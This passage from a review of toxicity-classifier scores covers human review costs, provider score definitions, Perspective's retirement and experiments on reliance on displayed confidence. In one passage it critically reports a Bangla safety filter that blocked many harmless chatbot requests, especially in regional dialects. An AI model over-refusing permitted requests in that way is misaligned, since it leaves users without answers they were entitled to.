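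Token probabilities contributed most to these savings, and leaving out stated confidence raised costs by roughly 5–15%. Bachar and colleagues also had the model write out its reasoning, but this inflated its confidence and worsened calibration, so they excluded it from the reported results.

On 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, the predictor cut the expected cost from $37 to $22 for GPT-4o-mini, but saved nothing over the best simple rule for Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.2-11B. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, it cut the cost from $51 to $40 and escalations from 90 to 20, but it was worse than the simple rules at ranking errors. The F1 scores imply that it caught only 8 of 45 errors, so it saved money mainly by sending very few videos to reviewers.

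### What the $38 leaves out

The $38 is not what it would cost to run the system. Trusting all of GPT-4o-mini's answers on the text data would cost $127, or about $0.85 for each of the 150 errors. At Bachar and colleagues' review-to-error cost ratio of 0.64, a review costs about $0.54, so 148 reviews alone would cost $80. Their formula gives a lower figure because it counts the savings from caught errors twice. Adding the cost of reviews to the cost of the remaining errors gives:

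| Policy | Reviews | Errors left | Cost of reviews | Cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust every answer | 0 | 150 | $0 | $127 | $127 |
| Escalate small leads | 331 | 33 | $179 | $28 | $207 |
| Error predictor | 148 | 45 | $80 | $38 | $118 |

The predictor is still far cheaper than the simple rule, but it saves only $9 compared with no review at all. With perfect reviewers, review saves money when its efficiency is higher than the ratio of review cost to error cost. Here the efficiency is 71%, only just above the ratio of 64%. The same calculation gives efficiencies of 49% to 58% for GPT-4.1 mini and two of the Gemini models, so trusting every answer would have been cheaper for them.

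This depends heavily on the cost ratio. If an error cost five times as much as a review, the three policies would cost $127, $84 and $63 in total, and even the simple rule would be worthwhile. Bachar and colleagues' test of other ratios doesn't help, because its relative costs go from 78 to 38 to 178 as reviews become more expensive, and the total can't fall when reviews cost more and the decisions stay the same.

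### An error predictor on GitHub

In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026) used an error predictor with real reviewers. A small language model labelled each conversation as toxic or not and scored it from 0 to 10 on eight features, such as dismissiveness and rising tension. A second model used the eight scores to predict whether the label was wrong.

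On 898 conversations that people had already labelled, the predictor flagged 80 and caught 69% of the errors, while a cut-off on stated confidence caught 14%. These percentages exaggerate the predictor's advantage because the confidence scores came from a separate prompt that produced fewer errors. The published figures imply that the model made about 42 errors with that prompt and 78 with the one used for the predictor. After review, about 36 errors would remain with the confidence cut-off and 24 with the predictor, giving joint accuracies of 96.0% and 97.3%. The confidence cut-off would need only 15 reviews, compared with 80 for the predictor.

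Rahman and colleagues then applied the predictor to 124,757 new conversations. It flagged 1,874, which two of the researchers reviewed in about 16 hours, or roughly 30 seconds each. They changed 169 labels, mostly from non-toxic to toxic. Review efficiency was 9%, compared with 68% on the labelled conversations, probably because 22% of the labelled conversations were toxic but fewer than 1% of the new ones were. An operator who planned staffing from the 68% figure would expect more than seven times as many corrections per hour as reviewers would make.

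The review still raised the number of conversations labelled toxic from 805 to 946. A check of 5,000 unflagged conversations found 11 more errors, which suggests that about 129 remained in the whole collection and that the predictor had caught a little over half of all errors. This estimate is rough because the sample contained so few errors.

### While an item waits

Simulations usually treat review as immediate, but posts have to queue for a reviewer. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) models a system in which the classifier decides whether a post stays up, whether it joins the review queue, and which post a free reviewer sees next. A harmful post that stays up while it waits keeps gaining views, so *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) treats the harm from waiting as proportional to those views, which the scheduler can only estimate.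 This suggests ordering the queue by expected harm instead of toxicity or uncertainty. A post with a 20% chance of being harmful and 10,000 views an hour would go ahead of one with a 90% chance and 100 views an hour, because the first has 2,000 expected harmful views an hour and the second has 90.

Chatbot users can rarely wait for a human moderator. Hassan and Hossain's Bangla filter marks uncertain requests for review, but in the tests nobody reviewed them, and the user got a fixed refusal or a request for clarification instead. The filter classified 20% of harmless requests as unsafe, but with the filter in front of BanglaLLama, a model that refused nothing by itself, about 43% of harmless requests went unanswered. Much of the difference probably comes from requests marked for review. Among harmless requests in regional dialects, 73% went unanswered. Human reviewers might have let many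 of these requests through, but the tests did not measure how many.

### When reviewers make mistakes

Suppose reviewers are wrong on a fraction e of the items they see, whether or not the classifier was right. They correct most of its errors but also overturn some of its correct labels. The formula becomes:

joint accuracy = classifier's accuracy + α × (review efficiency − e)

Take 10,000 comments and a classifier that is right on 92% of them. Reviewers see the 1,000 hardest comments, including 400 that the classifier got wrong:

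| Reviewers | Errors corrected | Correct labels overturned | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 400 | 0 | 96% |
| Wrong on 20% | 320 | 120 | 94% |
| Wrong on 20%, but copy the classifier's label half the time | 160 | 60 | 93% |
| Wrong on 40% | 240 | 240 | 92% |

A reviewer error rate of 20% halves the gain, from four percentage points to two, and a rate of 40% eliminates it. If reviewers with a 20% error rate also adopt the classifier's label half the time without judging for themselves, the gain falls to one point.

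In Bachar and colleagues' test, the predictor's narrow advantage over no review would disappear if reviewers were wrong on about 7% of escalated items, assuming their errors cost as much as the model's. If they were wrong on 20%, the total cost would be about $143, compared with $127 for no review.

Assuming perfect reviewers also favours queues of difficult items. Suppose an uncertainty queue has an efficiency of 40% and a toxicity queue has an efficiency of 25%. If perfect reviewers check 10% of comments, the uncertainty queue adds 4 percentage points to accuracy and the toxicity queue adds 2.5. If reviewers are instead wrong on 20% of the uncertain comments but only 5% of the obviously toxic ones, both queues add 2 points.

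Rahman and colleagues' reviewers seem to have found the flagged conversations harder. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.78 on flagged conversations and 0.978 on unflagged ones. The lower figure means they disagreed on at most about 11% of the flagged conversations they both reviewed. If each was wrong in half of those disagreements, each was wrong on about 5% of the conversations. This is less than the 9% efficiency, so the reviews probably removed more errors than they added. But the reviewers could see the model's label and explanation, and any mistake they both took from these would count as agreement.

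Hard items also take people longer to judge. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty*, Davidson (2025) asked 1,854 people to choose which of two invented posts was more likely to break a hate-speech policy. They took about 31% longer when both posts contained the same slur or neither contained one. If moderators slowed down as much on uncertain comments, they would review about 24% fewer in the same time, so the share α would depend on which comments the queue contains. Reasoning models also wrote more on such pairs, but the amount they wrote correlated only weakly with the time people took on individual decisions (0.15 to 0.19).

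Disputed items are also difficult to simulate, because the verdict may depend on who reviews them. A simulation that treats the majority label as the reviewer's answer would count every review of such an item as a success. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) had five copies of a language model judge posts from different viewpoints, such as free expression or harm prevention. The pattern of agreement in the copies' verdicts and reasoning predicted which posts human raters disagreed on, with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.61 for a single copy's stated confidence. They did not test whether sending such posts to moderators led to better decisions.

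Some studies don't assume that reviewers are always right. In *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021) trained a classifier together with a system that chooses among several reviewers with different strengths and biases. The combined system was more accurate and fairer than simpler methods when tested with simulated biased reviewers, and it also did better with labels from real crowd workers.

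Escalation can help even when reviewers are less accurate than the model overall. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), an AI rater was more accurate than human raters at judging whether statements were factual, even when the humans had AI assistance. Combining the two, with the AI's rating used where its confidence was high and the assisted humans' rating used elsewhere, was more accurate than using either alone, because the humans did better on some of the items where the AI's confidence was low. The researchers did not use separate data to choose the confidence cut-off, so the gain may be somewhat inflated.

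## What deployed services report, and how developers and researchers read it

Simulations of human review assume that the operator knows what a score means. Operators who rent a classifier have to learn this from the provider's documentation, and the large providers use "probability", "confidence" and "severity" inconsistently.

### Perspective

Jigsaw has explained Perspective's score differently over the years. In 2017, the public demo reported results as "X% similar to comments people said were toxic", according to The Daily Dot. An archived home page for Perspective API describes the percentage as the likelihood that someone will perceive the text as toxic. The developer documentation is more specific, explaining that a score of 0.8 means 8 people in 10 would perceive the text as toxic.

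The last two explanations differ if "someone" means at least one reader. If 20% of readers would object to a comment, the chance that one random reader objects is 0.2, but the chance that at least one of ten random readers objects is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89.

The training data may also encourage people to read the score as a degree of toxicity. According to an explanation that Discourse quotes, the model learned from people who rated comments on a scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy". These people judged how toxic a comment was, but the score is supposed to show how likely a reader is to call it toxic.

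Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, argue that Perspective's score does not correspond to the share of people who object, to severity, or to how common harm is. They cite technical notes in which Jigsaw explains that it normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic. Even if the scores were accurate on that dataset, they would be far too high for ordinary traffic, where toxic comments are usually much rarer. This is good reason to distrust the score as a probability, but they did not test Perspective's calibration themselves, so their argument does not show how far off the score is.

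They also point out that Jigsaw's definition of toxicity doesn't match its labels. The definition requires a comment to be rude or unreasonable and also likely to drive people away, but the instructions let raters call a comment toxic if it meets either condition. A rude joke that nobody would leave over could therefore be labeled toxic in the training data without meeting the published definition.

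Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit the published documentation doesn't mention. A long post that ends with a threat could get a low score because the model never processed the threat.

### Google's two versions

Google offers its Gemini models through two services with different filters. The filter in the Gemini API, described in Google's *Safety settings*, rates the probability that content is unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high. Developers choose a level, and the filter blocks content rated at that level or above. Google warns that this setting does not account for severity and compares two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first might have a higher probability of being unsafe, although many people would consider the second more severe. A developer who blocks only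 high-probability content might therefore block the first sentence and allow the second.

The version for business customers returns both a probability score and a severity score for each category of harm, according to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*. Both scores run from 0 to 1 and are divided into the same four levels, but in the sample outputs the levels begin at different points on the two scales. A severity score of 0.31 counts as medium, while a probability score of 0.23 is negligible and one of 0.72 is medium. A developer who sees two "medium" ratings therefore can't assume that the underlying scores are similar.

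The same setting can also produce different decisions depending on where the developer selects it. By default, the API blocks a response if either its probability score or its severity score reaches the chosen level. The Google Cloud console, a web page for changing settings, uses only the probability score. If a response has a low probability of harm but high severity, the API would block it under the "block only high" setting, while the console would allow it.

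Neither rule minimises expected loss, which depends on the probability of harm multiplied by its severity. Suppose a response has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, and allowing a harmful response is 50 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. If wrongly blocking a response counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.05 from allowing this one and about 1 from blocking it. The API's default rule would still block it if its severity rating was high. A developer can avoid this by combining the two scores in custom code, but only if the probability score is calibrated. Google Cloud publishes no calibration figures alongside its description of the scores.

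Google Cloud does promise some stability. It does not update the filter for a model version that it has already released, so a threshold should keep its meaning until the developer changes models. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, the filters are off by default, and the service then returns no scores at all. (The instructions for sending a request still list "block medium and above" as the default.)

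### Severity at Amazon and Microsoft

In June 2026, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, released a service that checks text for harm without blocking it. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) presents it as a way for developers to set their own thresholds at each step of an AI agent's work. For harmful content, the service returns a "severity" of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. AWS's *Score definitions* stresses that this number describes the content, not how sure the underlying model is.

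AWS defines severity as how strongly content matches the description of a harm category, not how much damage the content would do. "You idiot" matches the insult category almost perfectly but causes little harm compared with a credible threat. A developer who treats every score of 1 as an emergency could overreact to the insult and overlook a threat that scores lower.

The same service gives a "confidence" score for personal information, such as a phone number, and there AWS uses the word to mean the model's certainty. An older AWS interface, *GuardrailContentFilter*, also gives a confidence of none, low, medium or high for each of five kinds of harmful content, which are insults, hate, sexual content, violence and misconduct. The new service scores the same five categories for severity. A developer who moves from the older interface to the new service can't simply replace "high" with 0.8,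 because the two scales may order texts differently.

Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety rates text from 0 to 7, or on a shorter scale of 0, 2, 4 and 6. Microsoft intends the level to reflect how severe the consequences of showing the content could be. Its filters for language models use four named levels, from safe to high, according to its guide. None of these scales shows how certain a rating is, so a clear threat and an ambiguous joke about violence could get the same level.

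An operator can still get probabilities from such scales by labelling a sample of texts at each level. If 30 of 100 texts rated 4 break the site's policy, the estimated probability of a violation at that level is 0.30, with a standard error of about 0.05. Having few levels makes this easy but limits the choice of thresholds. With AWS's six values, thresholds of 0.65 and 0.75 flag the same texts.

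### OpenAI's changing description

OpenAI's free moderation service scores each text or image from 0 to 1 in each of 13 categories. An early guide for developers stated that "the scores should not be interpreted as probabilities." This sentence survives in a third-party copy of the guide, which has the Chinese title *适度* and describes a model called text-moderation-001. An answer in *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, a thread on the forum of the education company DeepLearning.AI, also quotes it.

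The early guide also warned that OpenAI would keep upgrading the model, so policies based on the scores might need recalibration over time. The current guide, OpenAI's *Moderation*, repeats this warning and defines a score as the model's "confidence" that the input contains content in a category. It omits the earlier caution against treating scores as probabilities, but does not say that developers may now do so.

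OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) introduced a model based on GPT-4o and listed "calibrated scores" among its improvements. OpenAI wrote that the scores "now more accurately represent the probability" that content violates the relevant policies, but the announcement included no ECE, reliability diagram or other measure of calibration. OpenAI also expected scores to be much more consistent across future models.

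A later information sheet, OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), reports only the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) for each category. This curve plots the share of flags that are correct against the share of harmful texts caught as the threshold changes. An area of 1 is perfect. In tests from September 2024, the model's results ranged from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content.

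AUPRC measures how well the scores separate positive from negative texts, so these figures don't show whether the scores are calibrated. The claim that they are may well be true, but a developer who wants to rely on it would need to test it on labelled texts.

| Service | Scale | Stated meaning | Calibration evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0 to 1 | Likelihood that a reader perceives the attribute | Normalisation on a half-toxic dataset |
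| Gemini API | Negligible, low, medium, high | Probability that content is unsafe | None in the settings guide |
| Google Cloud | Two scores from 0 to 1, each with four levels | Likelihood of harm, and magnitude of harm | None in the filter guide |
| AWS, new service | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | Strength of match to a harm category | Not a probability |
| AWS, older filter | None, low, medium, high | Confidence about the detected content | None in the field's definition |
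| OpenAI | 0 to 1 | Model's confidence that the category is present | A claim in 2024, with figures only for ranking |
| Azure | 0 to 7, or 0, 2, 4, 6 | Severity of the consequences of showing the content | Not a probability |

### How developers read the scores

In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer asks why the service flagged an image for violence when the score was only 0.35. The developer considers overriding any flag with a score below 50%, which treats 50% as the natural threshold. If the score were a true probability, though, flagging at 0.35 would make sense whenever a miss was at least 1.9 times as bad as a false alarm. In that case, about 35% of the images that scored 0.35 would break the rules, and the override would allow them all.

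The same developer then asks whether a sexual-content score of 50% means pornography or a woman in a short skirt, reading the score as a measure of severity. OpenAI's documentation gives no basis for this reading, but the confusion is understandable because other providers' scores do measure severity.

Someone replying in the thread explained that OpenAI does not publish its cut-offs and suggested that it return them with the scores. The service flagged the developer's image for violence at a score of 0.35, but OpenAI's guide shows an image that scored 0.38 for graphic violence and was not flagged in that category. Unless OpenAI changed its cut-offs between the two examples, it uses a lower one for violence than for graphic violence.

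Documentation for software that passes on a provider's scores can misdescribe them. *OpenAI Moderation*, a page in the documentation for Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail software, describes the service's output as a "calibrated per-category probability score". OpenAI makes the same claim about its current model. But the software also supports OpenAI's older text-moderation family, which the page does not distinguish from the current model. The first version of that family came with an instruction not to read its scores as probabilities.

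The software also rejects any text whose highest category score is above 0.5, even if OpenAI did not flag it. The highest score can be lower than the probability that a text breaks at least one rule. If a text had a 40% chance of breaking each of two rules, and those chances were independent, the probability that it broke at least one would be 64%. The software would give the text a score of 0.4 and accept it, unless OpenAI had flagged it. Real categories overlap, so the true probability would usually be between 40% and 64%.

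People can also drop qualifications when they summarise an announcement. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that its new scores represented probabilities "more accurately" than before, which could be true even if the scores were still badly calibrated. A summary in *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, states that the scores "accurately represent the likelihood" of a violation.

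These documents and posts show that such misreadings occur, and any developer who relies on the Mozilla.ai page could pick one up from it. These sources can't show how common the misreadings are, because developers who understand the scores have little reason to ask about them on a forum, and those who misunderstand them without noticing a problem don't ask either. Estimating the rate would require a survey or experiment with a representative group of developers.

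### Likelihood and degree in published work

Journalists and researchers also switch between describing how likely a text is to be toxic and how toxic it is. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reports that Perspective gave "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" a 32% probability of being toxic, compared with 3% for the same sentence about a French man. Calling the score a probability matches Jigsaw's explanation of it, but the article's opening describes some adjectives as "more toxic than others", which sounds like a statement about degree.

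Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023), in *Toxic Bias*, found that Perspective gave German text "significantly higher toxicity levels" than text in other languages. They estimate that, on average, moderation based on Perspective would affect four times as many tweets and users in German as in English translation. This result holds even though "toxicity levels" is a loose description of the scores, because a moderation threshold acts on the number whatever it means. The bias is just as serious if the score is a badly calibrated probability.

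The distinction matters more when researchers average scores. Suppose a forum's average Perspective score rises from 0.2 to 0.3. If the scores are calibrated to readers' reactions, a random reader now objects to 30% of comments instead of 20%. More people may object to the comments without any comment being more severe. A researcher who reports that the forum has become "50% more toxic" may lead readers to assume that the comments are also more severe.

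### The survey of 241 papers

To examine how research has used Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues searched three databases of academic papers, found 768 records, and confirmed that 229 papers used or studied the service. They found 12 more by tracing the origins of datasets. The first author sorted all of them by hand and used a language model as a check. The model's decisions matched the author's 97% of the time on which papers to include, but only 80% of the time on how a paper used Perspective, so the categories are less certain than the total.

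| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Comparison with other classifiers | 83 |
| Testing language models' outputs | 61 |
| Measuring toxicity in social science | 50 |
| Filtering training data for language models | 29 |
| Criticism of the service itself | 18 |

In 140 of the 241 papers (58%), researchers used Perspective as a measurement tool, so its errors could directly affect their results. Hartmann and colleagues argue that some of these papers made claims that Perspective's scores could not support. They object mainly to studies that used the toxicity score to measure something else, such as hate speech, political incivility or the safety of language models, without acknowledging the difference. For example, a polite argument for denying a group its rights may be hate speech, while a rude comment about a football team is not.

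The survey gives no count of the papers that did this, however, so it cannot show how common the problem is. It does cite a study of tweets by members of the US Congress in which such a substitution failed badly. Perspective's F1 score against human judgments of incivility was at most 0.33 at any threshold. Temperature scaling, or any other correction that keeps the texts in the same order, could not have raised that maximum.

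Researchers also turned scores into yes-or-no labels using cut-offs such as 0.7, often without reporting the cut-off. Harsh and colleagues showed in their benchmark that moving the cut-off on Perspective's scores can change the share of texts labelled harmful several-fold.

Some of the resulting errors are hard to detect because researchers used Perspective at several stages. Suppose it wrongly flags comments in African American English. Developers who filter training data with it remove many of these comments, and the language model learns less of the dialect. If they then test the model's outputs with Perspective, a model that avoids the dialect scores well. Hartmann and colleagues infer this cycle from how papers used the service, but have not measured how much it amplifies the original bias.

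Perspective's faults are also unusually visible because Jigsaw published training data, model cards and an early test in which harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Outsiders know much less about closed commercial services, so the amount of criticism Perspective has received does not show that it was worse, as Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge.

### Unannounced retraining

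Jigsaw had to retrain Perspective from time to time to keep up with new slurs. But it did not give its models public version numbers, and it announced changes only in an online group, where it said it could not announce every update. So researchers who scored the same texts in different years could get different results without knowing why.

In a 2023 study cited by Hartmann and colleagues, researchers used a later version of Perspective to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings for testing language models. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed in the other direction, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. A similar rescoring changed the ranking of 37 language models on HELM, a widely used set of tests. A newer language model could therefore have looked safer than an older one only because its developers tested it later.

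Retraining also affects live services. In 2021, Jigsaw announced that Perspective was processing 500 million requests a day and that the gaming platform FACEIT used the score to warn or ban players, who could appeal to a human moderator. If a retrained model gave lower scores to the same messages, a platform with a fixed threshold would ban fewer people without changing its policy. The operator could detect this by scoring the same labelled texts every week and checking whether the results had changed.

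OpenAI's users have a similar problem, since the name "omni-moderation-latest" can refer to a new model at any time. Developers who use the dated name, "omni-moderation-2024-09-26", should be better protected from unexpected changes.

### Replacing Perspective

Perspective closes on December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw is not directly helping users move to another service. A site that switches to another classifier will need a new threshold.

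Hartmann and colleagues published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets so that researchers can still compare new classifiers with Perspective. They collected the scores between May and August 2026 and recorded the date of each one. To limit privacy risks, they released only the scores and identifiers, so anyone who needs the texts must get them from the original datasets.

A site could use this archive to choose its new threshold. If 3% of suitable archived comments scored above 0.8 on Perspective, the site could set the threshold at the score where its new classifier also flags 3% of them. This would keep the number of flags about the same if the archived comments resemble the site's own, but it would not make the flags more accurate. A site that has kept its moderators' past decisions would do better to fit the new classifier's scores to those decisions, since they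 reflect its own policy and traffic.

Hartmann and colleagues doubt that any existing classifier can fully replace Perspective in research. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and covers 7 languages, compared with Perspective's 18. Guard models such as Llama Guard let users write their own definition of harm, so two studies with different definitions may measure different things. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with downloadable weights and clear version information.

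They also want a future service's score to reflect how much people agree, instead of the model's confidence. As with the choice of target discussed earlier, that would suit studying perception better than enforcing a written policy.

### Public statements and error rates

Large platforms that run their own classifiers also make public claims about confidence. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would require much higher confidence before its systems removed content, but gave no numerical thresholds. It estimated that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes.

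An average error rate is little help in predicting the effect of a higher threshold. Suppose a platform removes 100 posts, of which 50 have a calibrated score of 0.95 and 50 have a score of 0.75. On average, 15 of the 100 removals are mistakes, which is in the middle of Meta's range. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would prevent 12.5 wrongful removals but leave up 37.5 posts that break the rules. The change would be worthwhile only if a wrongful removal was at least three times as bad as a miss. A different spread of scores could have the same average error rate but a very different trade-off.

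The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to regularly publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, and the largest must break these down by official EU language. Platforms could meet a requirement like this with figures that are hard to compare. If users appeal against 100 of 1,000 removals and 50 appeals succeed, a platform could report an error rate of 5% of removals or 50% of appeals. Neither figure includes wrongful removals that nobody appealed against or harmful posts that the classifier missed.

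Accuracy and error rates also don't test calibration, because they describe decisions at one threshold and not the scores behind them. The breakdown by language could still be valuable, because a single European average could hide a bias like the one Nogara and colleagues found in German. Separate figures based on random samples of posts would give regulators a chance to see it.

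## Experiments on how people use displayed confidence

A moderator who sees "90%" beside a flag may accept the flag without much thought, ignore it, or read the comment more carefully. Researchers use "reliance" to mean how far a person's decision follows a model's output, and they call reliance appropriate when people accept correct outputs and resist wrong ones. Experiments can measure whether reliance is appropriate because the researchers know, or have decided, which outputs are wrong.

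There is little direct evidence about moderation. Only one of the experiments below used toxic comments, and it showed people a model's labels without any confidence figure. In the others, people judged possible lies, news articles, customer queries, photographs, incomes or quiz questions. Their results apply to moderators only if people treat safety labels in a similar way.

### Confident accusations of lying

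Judging whether a written statement is a lie resembles moderation because both involve reading a short text, and an adverse verdict accuses its writer of something. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) gave each of 373 people ten statements about events such as an operation or a car accident. Each statement came with a verdict from a lie detector that the researchers had invented. They told some participants, chosen at random, that the detector was 54% accurate and told the others it was 89% accurate.

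A slider showed the detector's verdict and confidence together, with "lie" at one end and "true" at the other. The detector's confidence had five levels, from "indecisive" near the middle to "very confident" near the ends. Participants gave their own answers on an identical slider, and Loconte and colleagues converted both sliders' readings to a scale from 0 (certainly a lie) to 100 (certainly true).

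When the detector called a statement a lie, people's answers were on average 19.4 points closer to "true" than its score. When it called a statement true, their answers were 5.3 points closer to "lie". The gap between people's answers and the detector's score grew with the detector's confidence. Loconte and colleagues concluded that people reject confident verdicts, especially accusations. They had predicted that people would stay closer to the accurate detector's verdicts when it was confident.

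People's changes did not improve on the detector. The 89% detector had an AUROC of 0.90 at separating true statements from false ones, but the people who used it had only 0.76. The 54% detector had an AUROC of 0.54 alone and 0.57 with people, a difference that could easily be chance.

### Room to move on the scale

The main outcome in this experiment is the distance between a person's answer and the detector's score, which can be larger when the score is extreme. Someone who ignored the detector and always answered 50 would be 5 points away from a score of 45 and 45 points away from a score of 5, and so would seem to reject confident accusations more strongly than less confident ones.

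People's average final answers are a better test. Adding the published distances to the middle of each confidence range gives these approximate values:

| Detector's verdict | Detector's score | Final answer, 54% detector | Final answer, 89% detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie, indecisive | 45 | 51 | 53 |
| Lie, very confident | 5 | 45 | 31 |
| True, indecisive | 55 | 61 | 63 |
| True, very confident | 95 | 72 | 80 |

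A very confident accusation from the 89% detector moved the average answer 22 points further towards "lie" than an indecisive one did. For the 54% detector, the difference was only 6 points. People followed confident accusations more than indecisive ones, especially when they believed the detector was accurate. Their answers were less extreme than the detector's, but this does not mean that its confidence put them off.

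The difference between accusations and clearances (verdicts of "true") holds up better. Both leave people the same room to move at a given confidence, so that can't explain the difference. When Loconte and colleagues compared only the size of people's changes, people still moved 8.1 points further after accusations than after clearances, a small effect of 0.23 standard deviations. As displayed confidence rose from indecisive to very confident, the distance people moved grew by 13 points for accusations but hardly changed for clearances.

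A general tendency to believe people could produce this gap. Participants' answers, averaged over accusations and clearances, were 7 points closer to "true" than the detector's scores, and a shift in that direction moves answers away from accusations and toward clearances. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume honesty by default and are wary of making a false accusation. Moderators might be similarly reluctant to call a comment hateful, but someone who reads abuse all day may well assume by default that a comment is hateful.

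Loconte and colleagues assigned confidence levels at random, so the 89% detector was right about as often when it was indecisive as when it was very confident. The best strategy with that detector was to accept its verdicts and ignore its confidence. With the 54% detector, moving away from very confident verdicts was sensible because they were barely better than chance. No group saw verdicts without confidence levels, so the experiment doesn't show whether displaying confidence helped or did harm.

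Earlier experiments that Loconte and colleagues review also found that people do little to improve a lie detector. In a 2021 study by Bennett Kleinberg and Verschuere, a classifier alone was right 69% of the time, but accuracy fell to chance when people could adjust or overrule it. A 2024 study by von Schenk and colleagues compared people who always saw a detector's predictions with people who could choose whether to see them. Those who asked for a prediction were more likely to agree when the detector labelled a statement a lie. A moderator who has to click to reveal a score might therefore give it more weight than one who always sees it, although people who ask for advice may already be more inclined to take it.

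### News articles and customer queries

AI help can also change how sure people are of their own judgments. In *The Explanation Makes Sense* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026), 124 people each classified three short news extracts as politically left, centre or right. They then saw a language model's label, with a short or detailed explanation but no confidence figure, and answered again.

People's average confidence in their own answers rose from 5.29 to 5.75 on a seven-point scale. It rose by almost the same amount whether the model's label matched the reference label for the article's publisher (0.46 points) or did not (0.45 points). But the model led people towards the reference label in the first case, where agreement with it rose from 68% to 76%, and away from it in the second, where agreement fell from 26% to 18%.

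These labels describe publishers, so an article from a left-leaning outlet may be neutral, and the model isn't always wrong when it disagrees with the label. Every participant judged each article twice, and no comparison group did so without AI help, so some of the extra confidence could come from rereading the extract.

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) compared a control group that had no AI help with people who saw an AI's prediction, with or without an explanation. The type of help accounted for only 2% of the variation in people's confidence, and adding an explanation did not raise their confidence further.

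Explanations had more effect on decisions in the news study. People changed 37 of 186 answers after a detailed explanation and 14 of 186 after a short one, so the odds of a change were about three times as high with the detailed explanation. Wang and colleagues generated the two kinds of explanation separately, and the model's label differed between them for 8 of the 60 articles, but the effect remained when they left those articles out. A guard model that writes a long justification for each flag might therefore persuade moderators more often, including when the flag is wrong.

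People can sometimes resist a model's errors more easily when the model is more certain. Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling*, asked 54 people to sort messages from phone customers into 21 categories. Some had no help, while others saw the five most likely categories according to one of two models, each with a bar and a percentage showing its probability. One model was right 44% of the time and the other 59%, but the less accurate model was more certain.

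People were right 72% of the time without help, 79% with the weaker model and 78% with the stronger one. When the weaker model was wrong, people chose its top category 11% of the time, compared with 26% when the stronger model was wrong. Desmond and colleagues suggest that confident mistakes made people suspicious of the weaker model.

Another explanation is that the stronger model's errors were harder to spot. A better model usually gets the easy messages right, so its remaining errors are more likely to be ones that people would make too. Desmond and colleagues varied accuracy and certainty together, so their experiment can't separate the two explanations. Under either explanation, choosing a more accurate moderation model may not make the moderators who use it more accurate.

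### Rules for trusting a toxicity model

In the one experiment on toxic comments, people decided in advance when to trust a model. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, recruited 240 crowd workers to write keyword rules. A rule might make the system accept the model's "toxic" label on any comment containing a particular insult. The system took no action on comments that no rule covered. A comparison group wrote rules like those many Reddit moderators already use, which report every comment containing a given word.

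Participants could search for a word, read the comments that contained it and see the model's labels, but not the correct ones. They earned a bonus when their rules reported toxic comments and lost money when the rules reported harmless ones. Half of them worked with Wikipedia comments similar to the model's training data, and the other half with Reddit comments, which were unlike that data.

On both sites, a larger share of flags were correct with the workers' rules and the model combined than with the model alone. The combination also beat the plain keyword rules on Wikipedia, but not on Reddit, because the model was much weaker there and a few insults were reliable signs of toxicity by themselves.

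Some participants also saw a list of the words that most influenced the model. The list helped them write rules faster, but on Reddit their rules, taken together, performed worse than plain keyword rules. Lai and colleagues think the list steered people towards common swear words, which often appear in harmless Reddit comments.

Even with a strict threshold of 0.93 on the model's score, only 58% of its flags on Reddit were correct. Keyword rules can help when the model gives the same high score to comments with a particular insult and comments with ordinary swearing, because a person may know that the model is reliable about the insult but not about the swearing.

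The experiment measured whether flags were correct and how many toxic comments the rules caught, but gave little weight to toxic comments that no rule covered. Site operators who worry mainly about missed threats would need to send comments not covered by any rule to reviewers or another model. Lai and colleagues also did not test whether showing people the model's scores helped them write better rules.

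### Better-directed trust without better decisions

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested what a confidence figure adds by comparing people who saw one with people who did not. The 72 participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. After they gave their own answer, some saw a message stating how many times out of ten the model was correct for similar people. Participants could then keep their answer or switch to the model's.

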